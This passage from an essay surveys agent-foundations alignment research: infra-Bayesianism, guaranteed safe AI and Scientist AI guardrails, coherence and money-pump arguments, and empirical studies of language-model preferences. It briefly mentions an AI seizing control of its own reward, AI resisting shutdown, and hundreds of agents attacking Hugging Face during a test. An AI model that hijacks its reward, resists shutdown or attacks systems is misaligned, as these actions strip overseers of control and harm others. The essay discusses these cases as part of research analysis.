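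This shows why the rule needn't make an agent too cautious to act. If the worst case covered everything imaginable, the agent might never act, because any action could conceivably end in disaster. But an infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses and learns which to trust, and some of them limit the probability of disaster. How cautious the agent remains depends on how narrow the sets become.

The sets also protect the agent from an opponent who can predict it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor called Omega, who has two yes-or-no questions and asks one of them. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A player can decline to bet, or can bet on an answer and win $1.10 if it is right or lose $1 if it is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each bet is worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, so he plays. But Omega knows the answers and what Bob will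 bet, and asks him a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so his average is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of about 48 cents a round.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Whatever she bets, she would lose on average under at least one of the distributions she considers, so she declines. Bob could also avoid losing by accepting that his bet and the right answer are linked, but he would have to give up the natural assumption that betting on an answer doesn't affect whether it is true.

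Infra-Bayesianism is still closely related to expected utility theory. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an infra-Bayesian agent can be described as an ordinary expected utility maximiser playing against an opponent, Murphy, who always picks the worst distribution allowed. Economists had already studied beliefs that no single probability distribution can express. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys that work. Kosoy and Appel's rule for updating such beliefs is equivalent to one from that literature. Their main addition was a theory of how an agent with such beliefs could learn by acting.

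So far, the regret bounds cover fairly simple problems. One applies to a gambler who repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs follow a linear formula. Kosoy has since announced further results, including a paper led by Appel that proves bounds for a broader class of decisions. Byrnes suspected that infra-Bayesianism might need too much computation to be practical. Kosoy saw no reason to think it needed more computation than the main alternative, and pointed to simple cases with efficient algorithms. Those cases are much simpler than the problems an AI would face in running a company.

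### What the proof would have to show

Kosoy proposes that an AI is aligned if it maximises the user's utility function, averaged according to the user's own beliefs. The AI could start from those beliefs and still be more capable than the user, because it would update them on much more evidence. If it started from very different beliefs, it might become convinced of something that the user would have rejected on the same evidence, and act on that.

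The AI still needs a way to learn what the user wants. Kosoy's proposal, physicalist superimitation, treats an agent as a kind of computation that an AI could find in its model of the world. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would look for computations that qualify as agents. It would identify the user as the agent in the tightest loop of cause and effect with it when it starts up, for example a person who reads its screen while it watches them through a camera. It would then work out the user's goals and choose the policy that serves them best across all the hypotheses. It would consider only the goals the user had before it started, so it would gain nothing by making the user's goals easier to satisfy.

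The proposal is imaginative, but it specifies what to compute without giving an algorithm, which Kosoy says is currently unknown. It also assumes that people have goals definite enough for a machine to infer. Kosoy answers that asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have values of some kind. That is fair, but the proposal requires values much more definite than the question assumes.

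In 2023, Kosoy wrote that most of the work lay ahead, but no obstacle had yet cast doubt on the whole programme. She thought extra researchers could work on many of its problems in parallel. She was still recruiting in January 2026, when she invited applications for mentorship, according to the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*.

### Blueprints and models

In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes between using a theory as a blueprint, which programmers can eventually turn into code, and using it as a model of a future AI that someone else may build quite differently. Kosoy wants her theory to become a blueprint, while Wyeth mostly uses theories as models. AIXI is useless as a blueprint, but he thinks it is a reasonable model of an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. He infers from it that such an agent would probably seize control of its own reward.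 Wyeth assumed that MIRI had wanted a blueprint. A commenter who had worked on Rice's paper said this was wrong, and that MIRI was mainly trying to become less confused and saw building an agent as a distant possibility.

Another commenter, whose argument closely resembles Kosoy's, proposed a scale with four steps from blueprint to model:

1. The theorems are about the exact algorithm that the AI runs, and programmers might even verify the code itself.
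2. The theorems are about an algorithm that is feasible in principle but impractical. The real code is very similar, and there are good arguments that the differences don't affect safety.
3. The ideal algorithm only inspired the real one. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation, and mathematicians can prove that it learns. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, and comparable proofs are no longer available.
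4. The ideal is something like AIXI, which nobody could run and which hardly resembles the real system, but there is some reason to expect that the two will behave alike.

For safety, the commenter wanted to be as close to the first step as possible. A reply said it was unrealistic to hope for better than the third or fourth, and got the answer "Hold my beer". The commenter also pointed out that even a theorem about the exact algorithm is worth little if its assumptions are false or remove the hard part of the problem.

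Wyeth is comfortable using abstract models to predict why an alignment plan won't work, but thinks it takes far more to conclude that a plan will. A plan fails if it has one fatal flaw, and a crude model may be good enough to find it. To show that a plan works, you have to rule out every fatal flaw, including those that depend on details the model leaves out. If a plan could fail in 50 independent ways, and researchers are 99% sure that they have prevented each one, the chance that it works is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%.

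Superhuman intelligence makes the difference larger, because the system will search for plans its designers didn't think of. That is why Wyeth likes models such as AIXI, which already describe what happens when intelligence has no limit.

But even a prediction of failure applies to a real system only if the cause of the failure is present there. AIXI seizes its reward because it plans to maximise reward, whereas a trained network may not be trying to get reward, as Turner objected to Christiano. Wyeth also mentions this difference. AIXI's failure is therefore a much weaker warning about systems that don't plan to maximise reward than about those that do.

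### Fixing only part of the design

Designers may not need a theory of the whole system. The comment with the four steps suggested that a proof could allow for a part that nobody understands. For example, a neural network might output actions, each with a formal proof that it is acceptable. The rest of the system would check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the network.

Guaranteed safe AI is one way to design a system to fit the theory. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI's behaviour meets the specification. The AI that chooses the actions can be a neural network of any design.

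Suppose a network runs a power station where boiler pressure must never exceed 100 bar. According to the world model, the pressure can rise by at most 3 bar a minute, and a relief valve takes two minutes to work. Engineers put the network inside a simple program that opens the valve whenever the pressure reaches 93 bar. The pressure can then rise by at most 6 bar, to 99. The verifier can confirm this with arithmetic, and the proof holds whatever the network does, as long as it can't interfere with the program or the valve.

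Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach. The approach suits uses such as power grids, which engineers can already model well mathematically.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also proposed a system that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) calls this system a Scientist AI and describes two parts. One would propose theories that explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. Both could be neural networks, but the designers would train them to estimate probabilities, not to please anyone or achieve anything.

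Such a system could help scientists, or check the actions of a less trustworthy agent. Suppose an agent wants to release a new microbe to clean up an oil spill. The Scientist AI gives 90% probability to a theory on which the chance of serious harm is 0.1%, and 10% to a theory on which it is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the release. An infra-Bayesian might consider only the 20% estimate. As in the coin example, the average can be badly wrong if none of the theories is close to the truth.

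Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to build a Scientist AI. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 are still trained networks that companies turn into agents and check mostly by testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. None of them is based on the Scientist AI proposal or on guaranteed safe AI.

### Can such systems compete, and would they be safe?

A safe design won't help much if everyone uses a more capable unsafe one. Kosoy sets a high standard for capability, because she thinks aligned AI will have to be powerful enough to defend people against dangerous AI. Wyeth wishes researchers luck in finding a rigorous alternative to deep learning, but suspects deep learning will be rather hard to overtake.

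In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described three ways her theory could help, only one of which requires a completely new kind of algorithm. Mathematicians might instead develop a good enough theory of deep learning to combine with hers, or engineers might design practical systems by analogy with simpler ones that they can prove safe. She thinks it is plausible that deep learning already approximates the efficient form of learning she is trying to define. These possibilities make the programme more likely to matter, but they move it from the first two steps of the scale to the third, where the proofs no longer apply directly.

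She also told Petillo that she expected to have several decades before AI threatened human survival. She said MIRI had turned to policy because it believed there was too little time left to develop the theory. If governments managed to slow AI down, she thought theory would be the best use of the extra time.

This objection is weaker against guaranteed safe AI and the Scientist AI, because both can use whatever networks turn out to be strongest. Their disadvantage is that actions must be checked first, and a company whose agent waits for approval will lose business to one whose agent doesn't, unless customers or the law require the check.

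Wyeth also warns against assuming that a learner is safe because people can read its code. AIXI can be written on one line, but the hypotheses it learns are arbitrary programs, and reading that line doesn't reveal what any of them means. The diamond-making machine had this problem, since its designer couldn't find the carbon atoms in its model of the world. A defender of Kosoy's approach replied that the approach doesn't depend on reading the algorithm, because one can prove things about a black box if it meets the right requirements. Kosoy likewise told Byrnes she was claiming only that a Bayesian regret bound is a useful requirement for future AI, not that such AI would reason in a Bayesian way.

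Byrnes doubts that anyone could prove such a bound without first solving the problems it is supposed to make irrelevant. He expects powerful AI to decide what to think about and how to improve its model of the world, much as an agent decides what to do. Such a system might avoid a line of thought because of where it would lead. To prove that the system learns well, researchers would have to rule this out, which would return them to studying strange failures one by one. Kosoy's requirements concern the AI's outputs, so researchers would also need a separate argument that it won't do harm in some other way, such as by hacking the computer it runs on. Byrnes's objection seems strong to me only for systems like those he describes, but language models that reason at length before answering already resemble them somewhat.

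Finally, a proof's guarantee holds only if its world model is accurate. If the boiler's pressure can actually rise by 4 bar a minute, it reaches 101 bar before the valve works, even though the proof is valid. Kosoy accepts this general point, and compares it to a provably secure system whose user chooses their birthday as a password. She replies that with a proof, we know exactly which assumptions we have to check, whereas an informal argument may depend on assumptions nobody has noticed.

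The engineers could also admit that they don't know the rate exactly. If their model allows for any rate up to 5 bar a minute, they have to open the valve at 90 bar instead of 93, and the station produces a little less power, which is a small loss. For an AI that talks to people, however, the model would have to allow for every way in which a sentence might eventually do harm, and nobody knows how to write such a model without ruling out everything the AI could say.

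## Whether advanced AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser

A designer who follows Kosoy can decide in advance what the system will maximise, but theorists who want to predict other people's systems don't have that choice, so they rely on the coherence argument. Steve Omohundro gave an early version in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has since developed and defended it.

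### The coherence argument

The argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. An agent's choices maximise expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes, exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The axioms cover preferences over gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
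- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

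The coherence argument applies the theorem to AI by adding two premises. The first is that someone can lead any agent that violates an axiom through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. The second is that advanced AI won't let this happen. Together with the theorem, these premises imply that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility, whatever program it runs. People who use the argument also assume that this conclusion helps to predict what the AI will do.

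The usual argument for the first premise is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay 1 for each swap to the option it prefers. It starts with A. A trader sells it B in exchange for A and a fee of 1, then C for B and another 1, then A for C and another 1. The agent wanted each trade, but it now has A again and is 3 poorer. After 100 rounds it is 300 poorer.

A similar money pump uses a coin flip to exploit an agent that violates independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C. It holds a ticket that gives it A on heads and C on tails. Before the flip, it pays $1 to exchange this for a ticket that gives it B instead of A on heads. If the coin lands heads, it pays another $1 to swap B for A. It ends up with A minus $2 or C minus $1, when it could have had A or C without paying anything by keeping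 the first ticket.

Nobody has found a money pump like this for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That looks odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a little safety each time. A theorist could assume continuity to keep the model simple, or do without it and accept a model that predicts less.

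The second premise is open to doubt, even though companies will work hard to make AI competent and paying to go round in circles is incompetent. An agent loses money to a pump only if someone operates it. A trader would have to know about the agent's cycle, have B and C to sell, and find this easier than taking the agent's money in other ways, such as lying to it. Removing every possible inconsistency also takes computation that the agent could use for something else. A situation with only 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ possible versions, and the agent's preferences over all of them would have to be consistent.

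Some organisations survive in very competitive environments despite having circular preferences. Suppose three directors are choosing between sites X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies still let their boards vote, presumably because such cycles seldom harm them or because voting has other advantages.

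An AI that designs its own successor might not remove a cycle either. The agent in the first money pump prefers A to C. A successor that kept the agent's other two preferences but had no cycle would have to prefer C to A, so it would pay to exchange A for C. The original agent would see this as paying to make things worse.

The second premise is easier to defend if it is weakened to the claim that competition makes AI more consistent where inconsistency is frequent and causes large losses. This weaker claim does not establish how consistent AI will become.

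### Options an agent can't compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems that people in AI safety had cited and found none showing that an agent must risk needless losses unless it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show that agents with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose money for certain, but they don't restrict preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument needs to establish.

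Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. In his example, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference with the dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No set of utilities can represent this, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg with a dollar would have more than the album.

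The money pump for completeness is meant to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers an egg and a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between either of these and an album. If it starts with the egg and the dollar, it might trade them for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. It would then have the same egg and one dollar less.

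But its preferences never forced it to accept either trade. Thornley suggests that it could follow a simple policy: never choose something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, the agent would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He argues that this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. (Thornley has since used preferential gaps in a proposal for AI that doesn't resist shutdown.)

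Rohin Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. If an agent can put a price on moving from any situation to any other, and no series of trades can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Shah acknowledged that an agent that can always name a price already has complete preferences. Thornley added that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics but not on whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake or only left out an assumption.

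Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them. Suppose an agent has two values that it can't weigh against each other, and it rejects any trade that damages either one. It is about to receive one of two equally likely offers. One adds 10 to the first value and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. The agent would reject either offer. If it committed beforehand to accepting whichever one came, it would expect to gain 4.5 on each value. Such a commitment looks like a first step towards a fixed exchange rate between the two values, which would leave the agent with no gaps.

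Thornley replied to an argument of this kind that it covers only a short-sighted rule, under which the agent refuses any single trade that is worse on either value. An agent that compares whole plans could accept both offers because together they are better on both values, and still have no exchange rate between the values for other decisions. I find this convincing, though the more such plans the agent makes, the more it will look like a maximiser to an outside observer.

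*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely, as the claim that any strategy which doesn't maximise utility could be made strictly better, and proves that it is false in general. It can fail, for example, when an agent has two values and three options, which score 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10 on those values. Neither of the other options beats the middle one on both values, but no weighted average of the values ranks the middle option first, because one of the others always scores at least 5. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between those two, it can expect 5 on each value, which beats the middle option. So whether an agent must lose by not maximising utility can depend on which options it has.

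### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Shah objected that even if, despite these problems, advanced AI does maximise expected utility, this wouldn't tell us anything about what it will do. A utility function can assign a number to a whole history of the world, including everything the agent did. The agent that pays 3 to go from A back to A is a perfect maximiser if we give utility 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those trades and 0 to every other history. We can make a robot that twitches forever a perfect maximiser in the same way.

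Requiring one fixed set of utilities doesn't prevent this, because an outcome can include the time and everything that happened earlier. "B at noon" and "B at one o'clock" are different outcomes, and an agent can rank them differently without contradicting itself.

Defenders reply that we should look at preferences over resources and results, not over histories. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital budget. Suppose a hospital spends $10 million on a treatment that saves one life per $1 million and $2 million on another that saves one life per $200,000. It saves 20 lives. If it moves $1 million from the first treatment to the second, it loses one life and saves five more, for a total of 24. A hospital that wants to save lives and doesn't make such moves is wasting money, whatever else we know about it. To avoid this waste, it has to value a life at the same amount of money in every treatment.

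We can apply this to AI because money, energy and computing power are useful for so many goals. An AI that wastes them will usually get less of what it wants, so the theory predicts, for example, that a capable AI won't spend them just to end up back where it started.

But the predictions come from the added assumption that the AI cares about results. If we described the hospital's goal as following its traditional budget, the same spending would be optimal. Assuming that an AI cares about results means assuming something about its goals, and a trained network's goals depend on its training. So we need an assumption from a lower level on the list before we can predict anything with the theory at the top. The power-seeking theorems have a similar problem, since they depend on which utility functions we count.

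Shah thinks coherence arguments can't establish on their own that AI is dangerous, but he doesn't conclude that it is safe. He thinks someone also has to explain why AI will have goals, and that there are plausible arguments that it will. An obvious one is the commercial demand for agents. That demand makes it likely that AI will care about results while it works, but it doesn't show that one utility function covers all of its work. An agent could want to fix a program on Monday and book a hotel on Tuesday because people asked it to, and be very good at both.

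### Garrabrant's objection to the ideal

Critics and defenders have mostly agreed that a perfect agent would maximise expected utility, and have argued about how close real agents will come to doing so. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks utility theory is a mistake even for an ideal agent. He argues that every defence of it assumes that once an agent observes an outcome, it stops caring about the other outcomes that were possible.

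The coin pump assumes that the agent forgets its plan once the coin lands. The agent preferred the plan "B on heads, C on tails" and paid 1 for it. After heads, the trader can make it pay again only if it compares B with A as if tails had never been possible. An agent that keeps to its plan refuses the second trade, so it has only paid 1 for a gamble it preferred.

An agent might have good reasons for such preferences. A parent with two children and one ticket to a football match might think it equally good for either child to go, but prefer tossing a coin to just picking one. If each child's going has a utility of 5, the coin toss also has an expected utility of 5, so a maximiser has no reason to toss. Garrabrant has suggested that in cases like this we should multiply the children's chances of going instead of adding them. Picking a child gives chances of 1 and 0, with a product of 0, while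 tossing a coin gives each child a chance of ½, with a product of ¼. The parent must then accept the result, even though tossing again would look fairer than sending the child who won.

A defender of expected utility can say that "going after a fair draw" and "going because a parent picked you" are different outcomes, and give the first a higher utility. That works, but it uses the same freedom to redescribe outcomes that made the theory trivial. If Garrabrant is right, we also lose the main reason to expect capable AI to become more like a maximiser, because some of its departures from the theory wouldn't be mistakes, so making it more competent wouldn't correct them.

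### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers have begun to measure how closely language models fit expected utility theory. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and made it say which it preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, since models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

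A model's answers to the same question can vary, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities that vary too. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 0.6 and each variance is 0.18, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

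The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, they valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at about the average of the utilities they assigned to the individual candidates.

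To test whether models act on these utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked them open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also included values no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's utilities, for instance, seemed to rate one Japanese life as highly as about ten American lives.

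This is good evidence that capable models give consistent answers to a certain kind of question, as we would expect from the coherence argument. Completeness is harder to establish this way, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" will name one even if it has a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but detecting a gap would require something like Thornley's test. They could take two outcomes that a model chooses about equally often, add a small bonus to one, and see whether the model's choices shift towards it.

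Newer models also do well on most of the axioms. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the preference between the first two. (This is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) Even models that almost always expressed a preference didn't necessarily treat two identical portfolios alike.

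Cycles are more common in some other tasks. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites a study in which models compared the quality of other models' answers. Their judgements were circular often enough that the final ranking depended on which model the researchers used as the baseline. The 2026 paper proposes that several rankings describe a model's choices better than one.

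### Do the preferences survive a change of context?

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they reworded the questions, translated them into other languages or put unrelated text before them. They didn't check whether the results held when the model made the choices as part of another task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices with no context, and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog.

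In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which has better "vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. All five models leaned more towards countries in the Global South when writing a video blog, and more towards the Global North when they had no context.

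A second experiment measured utilities for 50 outcomes. Their broad order stayed the same across contexts, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. With a change of that size, a model that traded ten of one thing for one of another in one context might trade about 25 for one, or four for one, in another. A hospital would be wasting money if the amount it would pay to save a life varied this much between departments.

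In the country experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most context-sensitive model, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive, with 15. This fits poorly with the claim that preferences become more coherent with scale, but five models are too few to establish a trend. A model that writes better may also be better at adapting its text to a format such as a video blog, which wouldn't mean that its preferences are incoherent.

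If that defence is right, a model's answers depend on how it interprets the task, so we can't use a ranking from one set of questions to predict what it will choose in another. We could say that the model has one utility function over combinations of choice and context, but this again would fit whatever the model does without predicting anything.

Models also depart from their own stated principles. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles models endorse with their choices in specific situations. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the comparison found substantial differences, and another study found that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

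### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Even a stable ranking might have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the earlier kind of experiment and found that one ranking per model and topic predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome highly in one version and near the bottom in the other. Other models, which didn't know about the incentive, judged which piece of work was better.

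If the models were trying to bring about the outcomes they ranked highly, they should have worked harder for them, but work for the preferred outcome won only 51.2% of the time, which Zhou and Ackerman couldn't distinguish from chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. It won 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled".

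The obvious weakness is that the sponsor was imaginary, so a model may not have believed in it. A model may also have learned in training to do equally good work for everyone. But the models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So a trained aversion to harm affected the work, but a preference that showed up only in forced choices did not.

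Whether an AI acts on its preferences matters more for coherence arguments than whether its answers are consistent. A perfect maximiser ranks outcomes correctly when asked and also works to bring about the ones it ranks higher. A misaligned AI is dangerous because it pursues outcomes in this way.

### Systematic or erratic errors

A capable AI that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail like this or just make a mess. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

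$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 104 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that outputs 96 half the time and 104 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance the "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests.

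Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance (inconsistency between attempts) made up more of the error. Those questions might just be harder, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of a model's attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

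As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues say this last trend is noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less error of both kinds, but systematic error (bias) fell much faster than erratic error (variance), so aiming for the right point improved faster with size than reaching it reliably.

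Hägele and colleagues predict from this that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents. In a blog post about the research, they imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with whether an AI coherently pursues a goal. This share can rise even while both bias and variance fall. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a better one has 1 and 3. The better model is far more consistent, but its error-incoherence is 75%, while the weaker model's is 40%. A superintelligence that almost never failed could score very high if its few failures were random. The critique also says that in most of the original paper's experiments,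 incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger.

Someone replying for the research team agreed with some of this. They said "coherence" was a confusing word for how consistent errors are across repeated attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially the alignment of superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

The finding about long reasoning has held up better, but its cause is disputed. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two possible answers to a question, while a long chain could lead to any of them. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of who was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds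 of failure, which have different causes and need different fixes.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect erratic behaviour, because only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a system could change over time optimise a fixed goal. But the first critic, with some help from Claude Opus 4.5, pointed out that the same is true of writing grammatical English. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are trying very hard to build ones that stay on task.

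A better reason is that errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts is one way to correct them. If the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 12, averaging four independent attempts reduces the variance to 3, and error-incoherence falls from 75% to 43%. An agent can't average over actions like sending an email or deleting a file, but it can often check its work before acting, and developers have good reason to teach it to do so.

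The experiments also needed tasks with a known right answer, because bias is measured as distance from a target. They couldn't measure what happens when developers train a model towards the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate in that case as models improve, so they recommend more work on badly chosen training goals, which are also a large part of what worries people who fear coherent AI.

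### What would count as evidence

For a test to be useful, researchers would have to specify in advance which outcomes matter, because otherwise any result fits some utility function. Suppose an AI runs a simulated warehouse for a year. Researchers could use its decisions in the first six months to estimate how much it will pay to deliver an order a day sooner, then check whether the same rate predicts its choices in the next six months, when it reports to a different manager and is buying vans instead of hiring staff. They could also offer it a series of switches between supplier contracts, each for a fee, to see whether it would pay to end up back with its original contract.

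The coherence argument would gain support if one set of utilities predicted such choices across very different jobs, predicted them better in more capable systems, and still predicted them when the AI had to give up something else it was trained to get. It would also gain support if a system refused kinds of money pump it had not been trained on. To support Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation in particular, someone would need to repeat Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with incentives that the models had reason to believe in, and find that the models worked harder for what they ranked highly.

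The strongest evidence for the critics would be systems that are plainly very capable but don't behave like expected utility maximisers. If an AI ran the warehouse better than any human manager, while the amount it would pay to avoid a day's delay doubled from one task to the next, and nobody could make money from the difference, that would show that competence doesn't require coherence. Stable preferential gaps in such a system would also count as evidence, particularly if it followed something like Thornley's policy and never lost anything by doing so.

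Long tasks in which developers have rewarded slightly the wrong thing are the informative cases for the dispute about errors. If repeated runs of a capable model go wrong in the same way, and more so in stronger models, the failures come from a goal. If the runs go wrong in different ways, Hägele and colleagues' prediction holds in the case they couldn't test. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents looks more like the pursuit of a shared goal than like distraction, but the agents were all part of one test, so they don't count as independent trials.

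## What has been proved from few assumptions

Nobody has yet used agent foundations to align a powerful AI, so the field's theorems are the best evidence of how tractable it is. Researchers have proved several results that assume very little about how an AI works, but most of them assume a good deal about the world the AI acts in, which limits where they apply.

### Logical induction

In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check. Ordinary probability theory doesn't answer this, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies a true one. An agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain of the digit too, whereas a sensible person who hasn't calculated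 it would give 7 a probability of about 10%.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this standard with one that a computer can meet. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Every day a slow but reliable process publishes newly proved theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. "Possible" here covers every way of assigning true and false to statements that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. (An efficient trader's computing time may grow with, say, the square or cube of the number of days,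 but not exponentially.)

Suppose an agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a proof appears on day 20. A trader who buys one share a day has risked at most $10 by then. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk, so this agent isn't a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If the agent charges 20 cents for one statement and 30 cents for another, and a theorem shows that at least one of them is true, a trader can buy one share of each for a total of 50 cents, and the two shares together must be worth at least $1.

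This resembles the money pump, except that the agent only has to resist traders with limited computing power. Someone with unlimited time could profit from the agent's ignorance of distant digits of π, but the limited traders don't know those digits either.

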